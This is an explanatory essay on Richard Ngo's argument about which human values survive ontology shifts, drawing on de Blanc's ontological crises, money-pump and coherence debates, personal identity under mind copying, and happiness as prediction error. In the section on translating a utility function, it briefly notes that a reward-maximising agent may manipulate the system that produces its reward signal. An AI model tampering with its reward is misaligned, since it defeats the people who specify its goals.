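# Richard Ngo on which values survive a change in our picture of the world

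## What happens to a value when the concepts behind it change?

*Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* is a short essay that the AI researcher Richard Ngo published in July 2022 on his blog, Thinking Complete, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. It is about values that rest on concepts which a better understanding of the world might dissolve. Ngo asks which human values "will naturally fit into much more sophisticated ontologies", and worries that not many of them will. He was then a researcher at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting (Filan 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). He later told the physicist Steve Hsu in an interview that before OpenAI he had been a research engineer at DeepMind and had spent a year on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. He now works independently.

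In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts in which an agent describes the world. An agent is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person or a robot. Most learning changes beliefs without changing the ontology. A chemist in 1750 who found that a log was damp changed a belief about the log but still explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to give off. A chemist who accepted the oxygen theory gave up the concept of phlogiston, so the question of how much phlogiston a log holds no longer had an answer. This was an ontology shift, a change in the concepts themselves and not only in the beliefs that use them. Some shifts discard less. Physicists kept absolute space as an approximation, and dark matter was added without replacing any existing concept.

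The same contrast applies to goals. A missionary who learns that a village converted years ago only has to revise how many souls still need saving, but one who stops believing in souls no longer believes in the thing the goal was about.

How bad it is to lose a concept depends on whether the concept figured in a terminal value, something the agent values for its own sake, or an instrumental value, something it values as a means to something else. A town council that fought miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, did so to protect health. After germ theory replaced the idea of miasma, the council still valued health and could look for other ways to protect it. Someone who wanted miasma gone for its own sake would have had no underlying value to fall back on. That person would need a reformulation, a restatement of the old value in the terms of the new ontology, and nobody has a general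 recipe for producing one.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc (2011) first stated the problem formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent in the paper has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. The agent's ontology supplies the list of possible states, and the function assigns numbers only to states on that list.

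Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Then somebody replaces its model with a quantum one whose basic concepts may not include atoms. The agent's utility function is undefined on the new states, which is different from rating them as bad or worth zero. The agent can now predict more accurately than before, but it can't rank any two outcomes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

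One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whenever its theory of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, does this by maximising whatever arrives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward signal is only a stand-in for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces the signal.

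His own repair runs backwards from the new ontology to the old. Take a new state, ask which old state it corresponds to, and read off the old utility. The correspondence may be uncertain, so the map gives probabilities, and the new utility is an average:

U_new(s′) = Σ_s P(s | s′) × U_old(s)

Here s′ is a state in the new ontology, s runs over all the states in the old one, and P(s | s′) is the probability that the map assigns to s when the new state is s′.

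Suppose a robot keeps a pond open for ducks, and its model of the pond has two states, frozen (utility 0) and open (utility 10). Its new model has three states: ice, slush and clear water. A map from the new states to the old ones sends ice to "frozen" and water to "open" with certainty, and sends slush to "frozen" with probability 0.7 and to "open" with probability 0.3. Ice is then worth 0, water 10, and slush 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. The robot can use these utilities to choose actions again, but the calculation doesn't show whether 3 is the right value for slush from the ducks' point of view.

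De Blanc wants the probabilities to follow from the structure of the two models, regardless of how their states are labelled. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. De Blanc searches for a pair of maps, one from new states to old and one back, that let either model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and a similar test applies to observations. He measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and keeps the pair of maps with the smallest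 total.

De Blanc's toy example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five places. To match the new places to the old ones, de Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points and took the best result. This mapped the new ends to the old ends, and the new second and fourth places to the old second and third. The new middle place was split almost evenly between the old second and third, with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. So the right end gets utility 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would have said without any mathematics. If the agent instead valued each step to the right, with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same map would give 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which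 also seems sensible.

The example is an easy one, though, because both models are corridors and the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. One reader in the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought it was premature to look for an algorithm at all, because choosing an ontology already involves many hard philosophical problems.

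### Where the map gives out

The repair can fail even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an agent's only terminal value is the salvation of a soul. It believes that the soul is either saved (utility 1) or lost (utility 0) from the beginning, that no action changes this and that no observation reveals it. The agent then adopts a model that contains brains but no souls.

If the map that scores best on de Blanc's test gives some brain state a 0.9 probability of counting as "saved", then swapping the labels "saved" and "lost" produces a map that gives it 0.1. The swapped map must score just as well, because the two labels play the same part in the old model apart from their names. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either number. If it averages the two, it values every state at 0.5 and is indifferent to everything. The formula still produces utilities, but they have nothing to do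 with what the agent used to want.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition under which a map is certain to exist. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about a pair of observable things but use different hidden variables to explain how the two are connected. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent can be sure its variable is computable from the second agent's, whatever the second agent's turns out to be, if and only if the first agent's variable meets two requirements. It must account for everything the two observables have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known, and each observable alone must be enough to determine its value.

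Temperature qualifies because every large chunk of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature, and someone who knows that temperature can learn nothing about the fine details of one chunk from those of another. The temperature-keeping agent of 2011 is therefore better off than it looked. Any new physics that makes the same predictions about the chunks, and fully explains what they share, has to determine temperature, whether or not its basic vocabulary includes atoms. The soul in the example above does not qualify, since no observation determines whether it is saved. Most of what people care about presumably lies between these two cases, where a good map may exist but the theorem does not guarantee one.

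Even a good map from old concepts to new ones leaves some choices open. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, imagines a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine then learns nuclear physics. Common sense suggests that carbon was "really" nuclei with six protons all along, but the old ontology had no isotopes, so the old utility function doesn't settle whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts. The entry compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which arises once people think of minds as built from parts and find that chimpanzees have some of them. Whoever redefines "person" in terms of those parts has taken a position on chimpanzees, perhaps without noticing. The 0.3 for slush is a small example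 of the same kind of choice.

### From robots to people

De Blanc ended by remarking that humans face ontological crises too, and that it would be worth finding out how they cope. Wei Dai took up the suggestion in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012). Dai starts with a robot that collects spare change around the house and whose world model is made of everyday objects. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the utility function receives particles instead of coins and throws an error, and the robot crashes.

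People have a model of the world rather like the robot's first one. Dai says it divides the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. It treats pain as a sort of tag on a person, and people can be selfish just by giving special treatment to the object labelled "self". A machine that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed physical description of itself before it could be selfish at all. Yet people who study physics don't break down, and Dai thinks this is because they never really switch to the physical model. They keep the everyday model, with their values attached to it, and use physics for particular tasks. Dai admires this trick but doubts that it will keep working in a future where minds are copied and merged.

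Dai is not confident that people could make the switch properly if they had to. Evolution built the everyday model piecemeal, and there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrariness in morals. In that case nihilism might be a fair response, and Dai thinks LessWrong's readers dismiss it too quickly.

People disagree about what a human ontological crisis looks like. LessWrong's glossary entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai thinks it is a mild case at most, because a world of gods, self, other people and matter looks much the same without the gods, at least compared with a world of particles. A commenter under Dai's post suggested a reason to think otherwise, distinguishing between learning that something is not fundamental and learning that it is not real. Apples still exist even though they consist of atoms, so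 a person who values apples can in principle restate that value in terms of atoms. A value that refers to something unreal can't be restated this way, because nothing real corresponds to it. If that is right, the size of a change in ontology is a poor guide to the damage it does to values, since most values may be translatable into the terms of particle physics, which changes nearly everything, while the loss of a single entity can leave the values that depended on it with no translation.

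### Do values come together or drift apart?

De Blanc was looking for one map, while Ngo was interested in what happens when there are many. *Science-informed normativity* (Ngo, 2022), from two months before the July post, begins with the debate over moral realism, the view that there are objective facts about what it is moral to do. Ngo proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether moral realism is true with the question of how far values converge or diverge as ontologies improve and people reformulate their values in reasonable ways.

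At what Ngo calls the moral realist extreme, people who start with very different values end up with similar ones, perhaps because their values turn out to refer to different aspects of the same thing. At the anti-realist extreme, which he says he has defended elsewhere, people who start with nearly the same values end up far apart, because the outcome is sensitive to small differences in where they start or how they reformulate their values.

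Ngo illustrates convergence with an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a hedonic utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to revise, but the egoist no longer has the concept of a single future self. Ngo suggests that a reasonable egoist will begin to care somewhat about the experiences of anyone who is "partially them", which brings the egoist's values closer to the utilitarian's.

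Suppose the egoist used to give weight 1 to every moment of their own life and 0 to everyone else's, while the utilitarian gives 1 to all. If the egoist's weights now follow degrees of identity, the weight on a person who is partly them might rise from 0 to 0.2, which brings the egoist closer to the utilitarian. But the weight on the egoist's own self in forty years might fall from 1 to 0.6, which moves them further away. Ngo says only that the two sets of values might end up significantly closer, which is about as much as the example supports.

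In the example of divergence, two people believe that coercing others is wrong and make real sacrifices to avoid it. Both come to see themselves as made up of subagents, parts of a mind that care about different things such as career, relationships or morality. They then have to decide whether it is coercion when the moral part gets its way by inducing strong guilt. One decides that the value only ever concerned other people, and keeps forcing themselves to do the right thing. The other decides that inner coercion is also bad, and lets the moral part impose its will less often. They agreed about almost everything before, but now live quite differently. In terms of the formula, one map assigns "guilt overrules the other parts" a probability of 1 of counting as coercion, the other assigns it 0, and the old concept does not favour either.

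Ngo offers the two cases as illustrations, and they cannot show which pattern is more common. The case that moved him towards realism was a shift from causal decision theory, which evaluates a single agent's choice by what it causes, to functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of a decision procedure that several agents may be running at once. A selfish agent using functional decision theory can end up choosing much as an altruist using causal decision theory would, for reasons close to the old moral idea of acting as one would want everyone to act. Ngo grants that functional decision theory is still very incomplete.

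Whether values converge depends on which reformulations count as "reasonable", because some reformulation will always prevent convergence. A person could, for instance, pretend to have the old ontology and keep acting on the old values. Standards of rationality are needed to rule this out, but they are themselves stated in an ontology, one that includes "beliefs" and "decisions", and that ontology may also change. Ngo therefore asks whether different conceptions of rationality converge as ontologies improve. If they do, "reasonable" can mean close to what they are converging on. If they diverge strongly, "anything goes". This gives no test to a person who has to reformulate a value today, since the point of convergence, if any, lies in the future.

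Ngo is more hopeful about convergence in rationality than in morality, mainly because mathematical results constrain how a rational agent can behave. Some of these results involve Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose judgements are inconsistent enough to accept them all. The July post opens with a doubt about what such a loss proves.

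## Why does Ngo start from an aversion to betting?

The July post approaches its question about values through the claim that an agent which does not maximise expected utility will predictably lose money. Ngo replies that whether the agent is losing the money or spending it depends on how one describes the outcomes. An agent that looks incoherent may just enjoy betting, or dislike it, and many people have one of these preferences. But every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet, so "betting" is not a basic category for anyone who understands uncertainty well, and a value that rests on it becomes hard to keep. The example is convenient because the ontology shift in it requires only probability theory, which we already have, rather than new physics.

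### Losing money or spending it

An agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total utility, with each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A coherence argument is an argument that an agent will accept avoidable losses if it does not maximise expected utility. The usual demonstration is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had and less money. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Somebody who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom.

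An agent has $10, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back, which leaves it with $7. No utilities for the three items fit these choices, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the offers keep coming, the agent runs out of money at the tenth swap.

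We can instead define an outcome as everything that has happened, not just what the agent holds at the end, and define its utility as the dollars left plus 2 for every swap in a direction the agent likes.

| Stage | Holding | Dollars left | Swaps so far | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| C for B | B | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| B for A | A | 7 | 3 | 13 |

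By this count, the agent is better off after every trade, because it pays one dollar for something it values at two. It is like a person who buys a ticket for a fairground ride that ends where it began.

Ngo had made this point at length in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He describes an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. These choices are inconsistent if the agent assigns utilities to the state of the world at a single moment, but not if it assigns them to whole histories, and no theorem rules out utilities over histories. Ngo credits Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, with observing that any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. It is also natural to care about histories. If someone wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand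 years, their success can't be determined from the state of the world at any single moment, because the records may be missing or false. Even an agent that cares only about states never quite gets back to the same one, since it returns to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip. Ngo later added a note that he was rethinking the details but stood by the overall argument.

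Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, objects that if people may split outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices can be irrational. He would treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He also thinks it is irrational to care about the mere fact that one could have kept A for free.

Gustafsson also has a money pump that is harder to explain away. The agent holds A and knows all the offers in advance. It can pay $1 now to keep A and hear no more offers. If it refuses, it can swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that, it can swap A for C. At the last offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between keeping A with a dollar less and ending up with B, so if the agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, it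 pays.

The agent with the utilities in the table would instead wait for the third offer and take C, the only swap here that it enjoys. This gives it a utility of 12, compared with 9 for paying at once. The agent that loves trades is therefore different from the agent with circular preferences, although they behave alike in the simple pump. Some other utility function over histories would fit the agent that pays, but it would have to reward paying and getting nothing in return.

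Ngo's claim that the choice of outcomes is "pretty arbitrary" is too strong if Gustafsson is right, but Ngo needs only a much weaker claim for betting. Gustafsson's rule allows any difference that a person may reasonably care about, and few people think it irrational to spend $20 on an evening of poker.

### A price on certainty

Economists have alluded to this sort of preference for over a century, under the name "utility of gambling". Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, points out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding theory of expected utility leaves out any pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, show why these feelings are so hard to add to the theory. In their model, an agent values risky options by expected utility but values sure outcomes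 on a separate scale.

Suppose the agent counts each dollar as 1 and adds a bonus of 5 for certainty. Then $100 for sure is worth 105, while an even chance of $101 or $102 is worth 101.5. The agent takes the $100, although every possible result of the gamble would have been better. Diecidue and his colleagues show that a utility of gambling leads almost unavoidably either to choices like this or to intransitive preferences, such as the circular ones above. Ngo's agent that passes up a "sure thing" makes the first kind of choice. One can call that agent incoherent, or say that it dislikes gambling enough to give up a dollar or two to avoid it.

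Yudkowsky discusses a similar preference in connection with the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

and the second implies

0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m).

Doubling the second line gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function fits both. Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump by adding a coin toss that decides whether the person gets to play. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to switch from the sure $1 million to the $5 million gamble. If the toss lets them play, they pay another penny to switch back.

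Someone might reply that certainty feels good. Yudkowsky grants that this "may just be a fact about what you value", even though it falls outside the formalism. He only doubts that a minute of comfort is worth so much when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. So Yudkowsky, a leading defender of coherence arguments, accepts most of Ngo's third step and disagrees mainly about how much that comfort is worth.

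### Do the theorems exist?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems of the kind people in AI safety appeal to. Such a theorem would show that any agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility is liable to choose an option that is worse for it in some respect than another available option and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but their theorem is not about losses. The Dutch book results are about losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete.

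Thornley thinks completeness is the weak spot. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. In Thornley's example, a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. This person isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. A trader might then get them to swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But the person can prevent this by never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley argues that someone with some foresight about the coming trades can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference.

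Wentworth and Lorell gave the main reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to two people who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. The pair does better on average by agreeing to give up these vetoes with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of some of the mushroom. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has a reason to complete them.

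Sami Petersen disputed this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He proved that, under fairly broad conditions, an agent can avoid sure losses without completing its preferences if it looks ahead and avoids plans that are worse than options it had earlier. The pizza eaters judge each offer without looking ahead, so his proofs do not directly apply to them.

Ngo's argument depends little on who is right. He brings up the theorems to question what a loss of money proves, and if Thornley is right, they prove even less than Ngo supposed. The step about the concept of betting doesn't depend on any theorem about losses. The dispute matters more for how much pressure an agent is under to give up odd preferences, though that pressure has sources other than a theorem. Katja Grace's article for the research group AI Impacts, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*,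 lists three: the agent has an incentive to reform itself, its makers have an incentive to make it more coherent, and coherent rivals have some advantage over it. An agent that pays to avoid bets may be at a disadvantage to such rivals whether or not it regards the payments as losses.

### When everything is a bet

Decision theory treats taking a job or crossing a road just as it treats a wager on a horse, because all three have uncertain outcomes. In the model of Diecidue and colleagues, an agent averse to gambling gives certainty a special value, which affects its choices only when one of the options is riskless. If no option ever is, the agent still has the aversion but chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser would.

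A commenter under the July post denied that everything is a bet. They argued that buying groceries has very low risk and moderate reward, while betting has high risk and high reward, so a person can consistently buy groceries and oppose betting. On this view, investing in a startup is a bet, but getting out of bed is not.

This does show that the value can survive in some form. "Avoid large risks" is a usable rule even where risk is a matter of degree. But it is a reformulation, and the old value does not determine its details. Suppose a $300,000 house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, and insurance costs $400. Buying the policy means betting $400 that there will be a fire, at an average loss of $100, while going without it means betting the house that there won't be. Someone who objects to putting money on uncertain events should stay uninsured, while someone who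 objects to large swings in fortune should insure. Both might have called themselves opponents of betting for years without noticing that they disagreed. So the aversion needs restating, but that is a weaker conclusion than Ngo's claim that it is hard to go on endorsing.

### From genes to values

Ngo generalises from betting using an account of where values come from. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and gave people innate drives, such as hunger and fear, that served as proxies for it. People learn heuristics for satisfying those drives, and their values are generalisations of those heuristics. An aversion to betting could arise this way. If ancestors who risked all their stored food left fewer descendants, people would have evolved a fear of losses. A child who found that playing for money tended to end in losses might then grow up to believe that gambling is wrong.

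Ngo grants that a person can say "this originated as a heuristic/proxy, but I terminally value it". He thinks this is hard to sustain in practice, and harder still at scale, because heuristics tend to be limited, messy concepts that don't hold up once people understand them deeply. In *Science-informed normativity* he had written that evolved instincts and emotions use a more primitive ontology than the rest of the brain, so people already have plenty of practice in moving values from one ontology to another, though some people never manage it.

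But a value's origin doesn't by itself make it unstable. The sense of hot and cold is a messy evolved proxy, since metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature. Yet it led people to the concept of temperature, which survives new physics about as well as any concept does. Most parents who learn that natural selection shaped their love for their children still love them, and "my child" means much the same to them as before.

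On Ngo's account, the trouble comes from the concept being messy, and the value's origin is only a reason to expect messiness. It is a decent reason, because selection and learning favoured rules that worked in the situations people actually met, and put little pressure on those rules to give clear answers elsewhere. But this leaves open how many values have serious gaps, and one would have to check them case by case. The betting example doesn't directly support this part of the argument, because the aversion is damaged by the fact that bets are everywhere, which someone could accept without knowing how the aversion arose.

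The commenter who defended groceries also objected that heuristics are only guides to our values, not the values themselves, which is why people drop them when they turn out to be unhelpful. This is true of anything instrumental. A man who avoided casinos to keep his family solvent can learn some probability theory and buy insurance without becoming less devoted to his family. But the objection assumes that there are values underneath the heuristics. In Ngo's account, beneath the heuristics are drives, and beneath those is genetic fitness, which hardly anyone would accept as what they had wanted all along. The commenter named true love as something to value whether or not it leads to greater utility. Ngo would presumably count that as another generalised heuristic. If so, there may be nothing deeper to guide its revision, and its survival depends on how well the concept of love withstands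 changes in our picture of the world.

### The agent who admits to being unreasonable

Ngo had considered a more stubborn response in the May essay. An agent might accept that "soul" is not a meaningful concept and still value people's souls. Ngo would call this irrational, and most such agents care enough about rationality to mind. If the agent admits to being irrational and refuses to stop, the standard answer is "you lose", because others can exploit it, for instance with Dutch books. The agent may then say that it won't take bets from bookmakers. Ngo replies that once it sees every decision under uncertainty as a bet, it can no longer refuse them all, or at least has to be much more unreasonable to try.

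He also thinks "you lose" becomes more persuasive as the world gets bigger, partly because the losses from discounting the future compound. Another reason is that an agent that ignores all probabilities below one in a million might be hard to exploit in a small world, but could lose a lot of value in many branches of a multiverse where every possible outcome occurs in proportion to its probability.

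The July post weakens this answer. If an agent can count the money it pays out as well spent, so can one that values souls. Telling it "you lose" will move it only if it cares more about the money than about what it thinks it is buying. It also isn't obvious that anyone could money-pump this agent, since paying every month for prayers for the dead costs money but doesn't involve a circle of trades.

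The reply about bookmakers has a different weakness. Crossing a road is a gamble, but nobody sets the odds after studying the pedestrian's beliefs, as a bookmaker can. Yudkowsky notes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that when an intelligent counterparty chooses which side of a bet to take, the choice is evidence about the event. An agent that refuses wagers on terms somebody else has picked can still cross roads and buy groceries. If its judgements are inconsistent, it will make some poor decisions, but a bookmaker will have no chance to exploit the inconsistency for a guaranteed win. Game theory also distinguishes playing against chance from playing against an opponent, so this version of the aversion to betting may be the most likely to survive in a more sophisticated ontology.

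## Which human values does Ngo expect to lose their sense?

Ngo worries that values people care about much more than an aversion to betting will also lose their sense: personal survival, once people can copy minds; the satisfaction of preferences, once engineers can build minds that want whatever is easiest to supply; happiness, once scientists understand minds well; and caring less about the future, once people can predict growth over very long periods. Each is threatened for a different reason, and only happiness is at much risk of turning out not to be a coherent thing.

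### Survival in a world of copies

At present each body carries one set of memories, and a person survives when both continue together. Copying would separate them. Imagine Ana, a bookkeeper whose mind runs on a computer. One morning she makes ten copies of herself, each of which earns $100 and costs $20 to run. That evening she deletes all ten, losing only their memories of the day's bookkeeping, and keeps the $800 profit. If each deletion is a death, Ana has killed ten people for $80 each. If it is more like forgetting a day's work, anyone who refuses to do the same gives up $800 a day for nothing. As with betting, refusing can be described as losing money or as spending it, but to choose between these descriptions Ana would need to know what she was buying, and the ordinary concept of survival doesn't settle that.

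In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think such questions could arise on a huge scale. Economic pressure might lead hardware owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often and immediately replace each one with a copy of the newest edition. They add that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from.

Philosophers have long studied a simpler case called fission, in which one person divides into two. Say a machine scans Ana, destroys the original and wakes a copy in a room on the left. Many people would say that she has survived. If the machine also wakes a copy in a room on the right, she can't be both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick either. So whether the person on the left is Ana depends on what happens in a room that this person never sees. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons,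 Populations, and Value*, argues that almost every account of personal identity makes it depend on outside events in some implausible way. Kowalczyk concludes that identity has no moral importance, because nothing of moral importance could depend on such events.

Kowalczyk also argues that identity is indeterminate in such cases, and relates this to the philosopher Hartry Field's claim about Newtonian physics. Relativity distinguishes two quantities where Newton had only mass, and Field argued that nothing settles which of them Newton's word referred to. Newtonians did not notice because the two are almost equal at low speeds. "The same person" may similarly have worked because nobody had yet met a case in which the things it covers did not occur together.

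Eighty good years of experience could belong to one mind that runs for eighty years or to two copies that run for forty years each. Someone who wants the highest average welfare per life will prefer the single mind, with 80 units per life instead of 40, although the total is the same. If identity doesn't matter, they must give up that preference. But according to Kowalczyk, the arguments show at most that value can't depend on how stages of experience are grouped into lives. It might still depend on other relations between the stages, such as how equally welfare is spread over them.

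A commenter under the July post objected that copies are not free even if they cost nothing to make. The commenter cares about people that similar to themselves, would not want them to do slave labour even temporarily, and would gain nothing from copies who earned and spent their own money. This is a good reply on Ana's behalf, because she can refuse the $800 by deciding only that the copies are people, without deciding whether they are her. It doesn't show that valuing her own survival still makes sense, though, since her concern for the ten copies is a concern for others.

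Another commenter suggested that self-preservation is a special case of preserving learned information, and guessed that most people would move to a better medium than the brain if there were one. On that view, Ana does little harm on Monday evening, particularly if the copies leave notes. Parfit's egoist, whose concern depends on the degree of identity, would object more strongly, because each copy is almost entirely Ana. All of these views recognisably derive from wanting to survive, but they differ on how much harm Ana does in an ordinary working day.

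### Preferences that are easy to meet

Utilitarianism began with Jeremy Bentham as a theory about happiness and suffering, but later versions mostly turned to the fulfilment of preferences, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*. Economists like preferences partly because they can measure them from people's choices. For humans, getting what they want is a tolerable measure of how well their lives are going, because their wants are hard to change and usually relate to their needs.

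Neither condition holds for minds that engineers can design. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. The star-lover is completely satisfied from its first moment. These minds may also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom suppose at one point that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Each month of a human's partly satisfied life would then use as much energy as 120 months of complete satisfaction. Anyone who simply adds up satisfied preferences should want to fill the world with star-lovers.

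One response is to rule out silly preferences. Many philosophers already exclude sadistic ones, and some exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require that the mind endorse its own preference, or that it feel joy or stress depending on how things go. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such restrictions would exclude easily satisfied minds, since engineers could give a mind preferences for love, knowledge and achievement, with all the right feelings, and satisfy them in virtual reality. But that example is much weaker, because creating a mind that enjoys its friends and knowledge is far less absurd than creating one that is content about the number of stars.

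I think a more promising reply separates satisfying a preference from creating a satisfied one.

 

It is good to feed the hungry, but few people would make someone hungry in order to feed them. On this view, adding star-lovers to the world does no good, while the preferences of existing people matter as much as before. It is also wrong for a surgeon to replace a cellist's wish to play with a wish for fourteen stars, because the original wish goes unmet even though the number of satisfied preferences goes up. A drawback of the view is that creating people with rich and satisfied lives is not good in itself either, at least if satisfied preferences are all that makes a life good.

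The concept of a preference still makes sense in all these cases. Shulman and Bostrom treat preferences as whatever helps to explain the behaviour of a goal-directed process, a definition that covers digital minds without any theory of consciousness. The assumption that satisfying a preference is good, whatever the preference is for, does fail, but philosophers could see its weakness from the grass-counter alone. So the example fits Ngo's account of values as generalised heuristics better than it fits his claim about ontologies, because people used satisfaction as a sign of a good life, and that sign is unreliable when somebody can manufacture satisfaction.

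### Happiness and surprise

Ngo's argument about happiness starts from reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected. If happiness comes from positive errors, people are happy when things go better than they expected. Suppose a man expects 4 units of reward from a new bakery's buns and gets 10. After each visit, he raises his expectation by half the error.

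| Visit | Expected | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9.25 | 10 | 0.75 |

By the fourth visit, the buns are as good as ever and his beliefs about them are nearly right, but most of his happiness is gone. He could keep it only if he went on expecting 4.

Accurate beliefs don't rule out happy moments. Someone who has an even chance of getting 0 or 10, and correctly expects 5, will have an error of +5 half the time and −5 the other half. But the average error is zero, and it stays zero if the larger prize doubles and the person learns to expect 10. People with accurate expectations could therefore become happier on average only by becoming more pessimistic than the facts warrant, not by having better lives, which makes happiness in this sense an odd thing to pursue.

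Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a more careful version for artificial agents that learn from rewards, and find it compatible with empirical research on humans. They define happiness as the temporal difference error, which also counts changes in what the agent expects later. Leaving out any discounting, this is

happiness = reward now + value expected from here on − value expected before

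Suppose a woman expects the rest of her year to be worth 50. She opens a letter offering her a free holiday, and now expects 60. She has received nothing yet, but her happiness is 0 + 60 − 50 = 10. If the holiday goes exactly as she expected, her happiness is zero throughout it.

Ngo adds that happiness may conflict with effective action if prediction errors serve to update a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do. Suppose a man correctly values an evening walk at 4 and an evening on the sofa at 2. A device gives him a false error of +6 while he is on the sofa. If he again learns from half of the error, his estimate for the sofa rises to 5. The next evening he stays in and misses the better option, because the deliberately produced error has corrupted what he learned.

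The commenter who defended groceries denied that happiness has much to do with surprise. They know exactly how well their favourite singers sing, and listening still makes them very happy. A defender of the theory might answer that the relevant predictions are made deep in the brain, where they may lag behind what the listener consciously knows. That could be true, but Ngo would then have to give up part of his conclusion, because happiness and accurate beliefs can coexist if the inaccurate prediction is not one of the listener's beliefs.

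Another commenter asked what the effective action was supposed to achieve, and suspected that Ngo had in mind agents giving up everything good to become better replicators in a "grim Malthusian future". Ngo replied that he was not saying this, and added a clarification to the post. He wrote that if there were only a trade-off, people might still choose to sacrifice accurate beliefs and effective action for happiness. He was suggesting instead that happiness "might not actually be a concept which makes much sense" to someone who completely understood minds. He mentioned the Buddhist view of happiness as an illusion.

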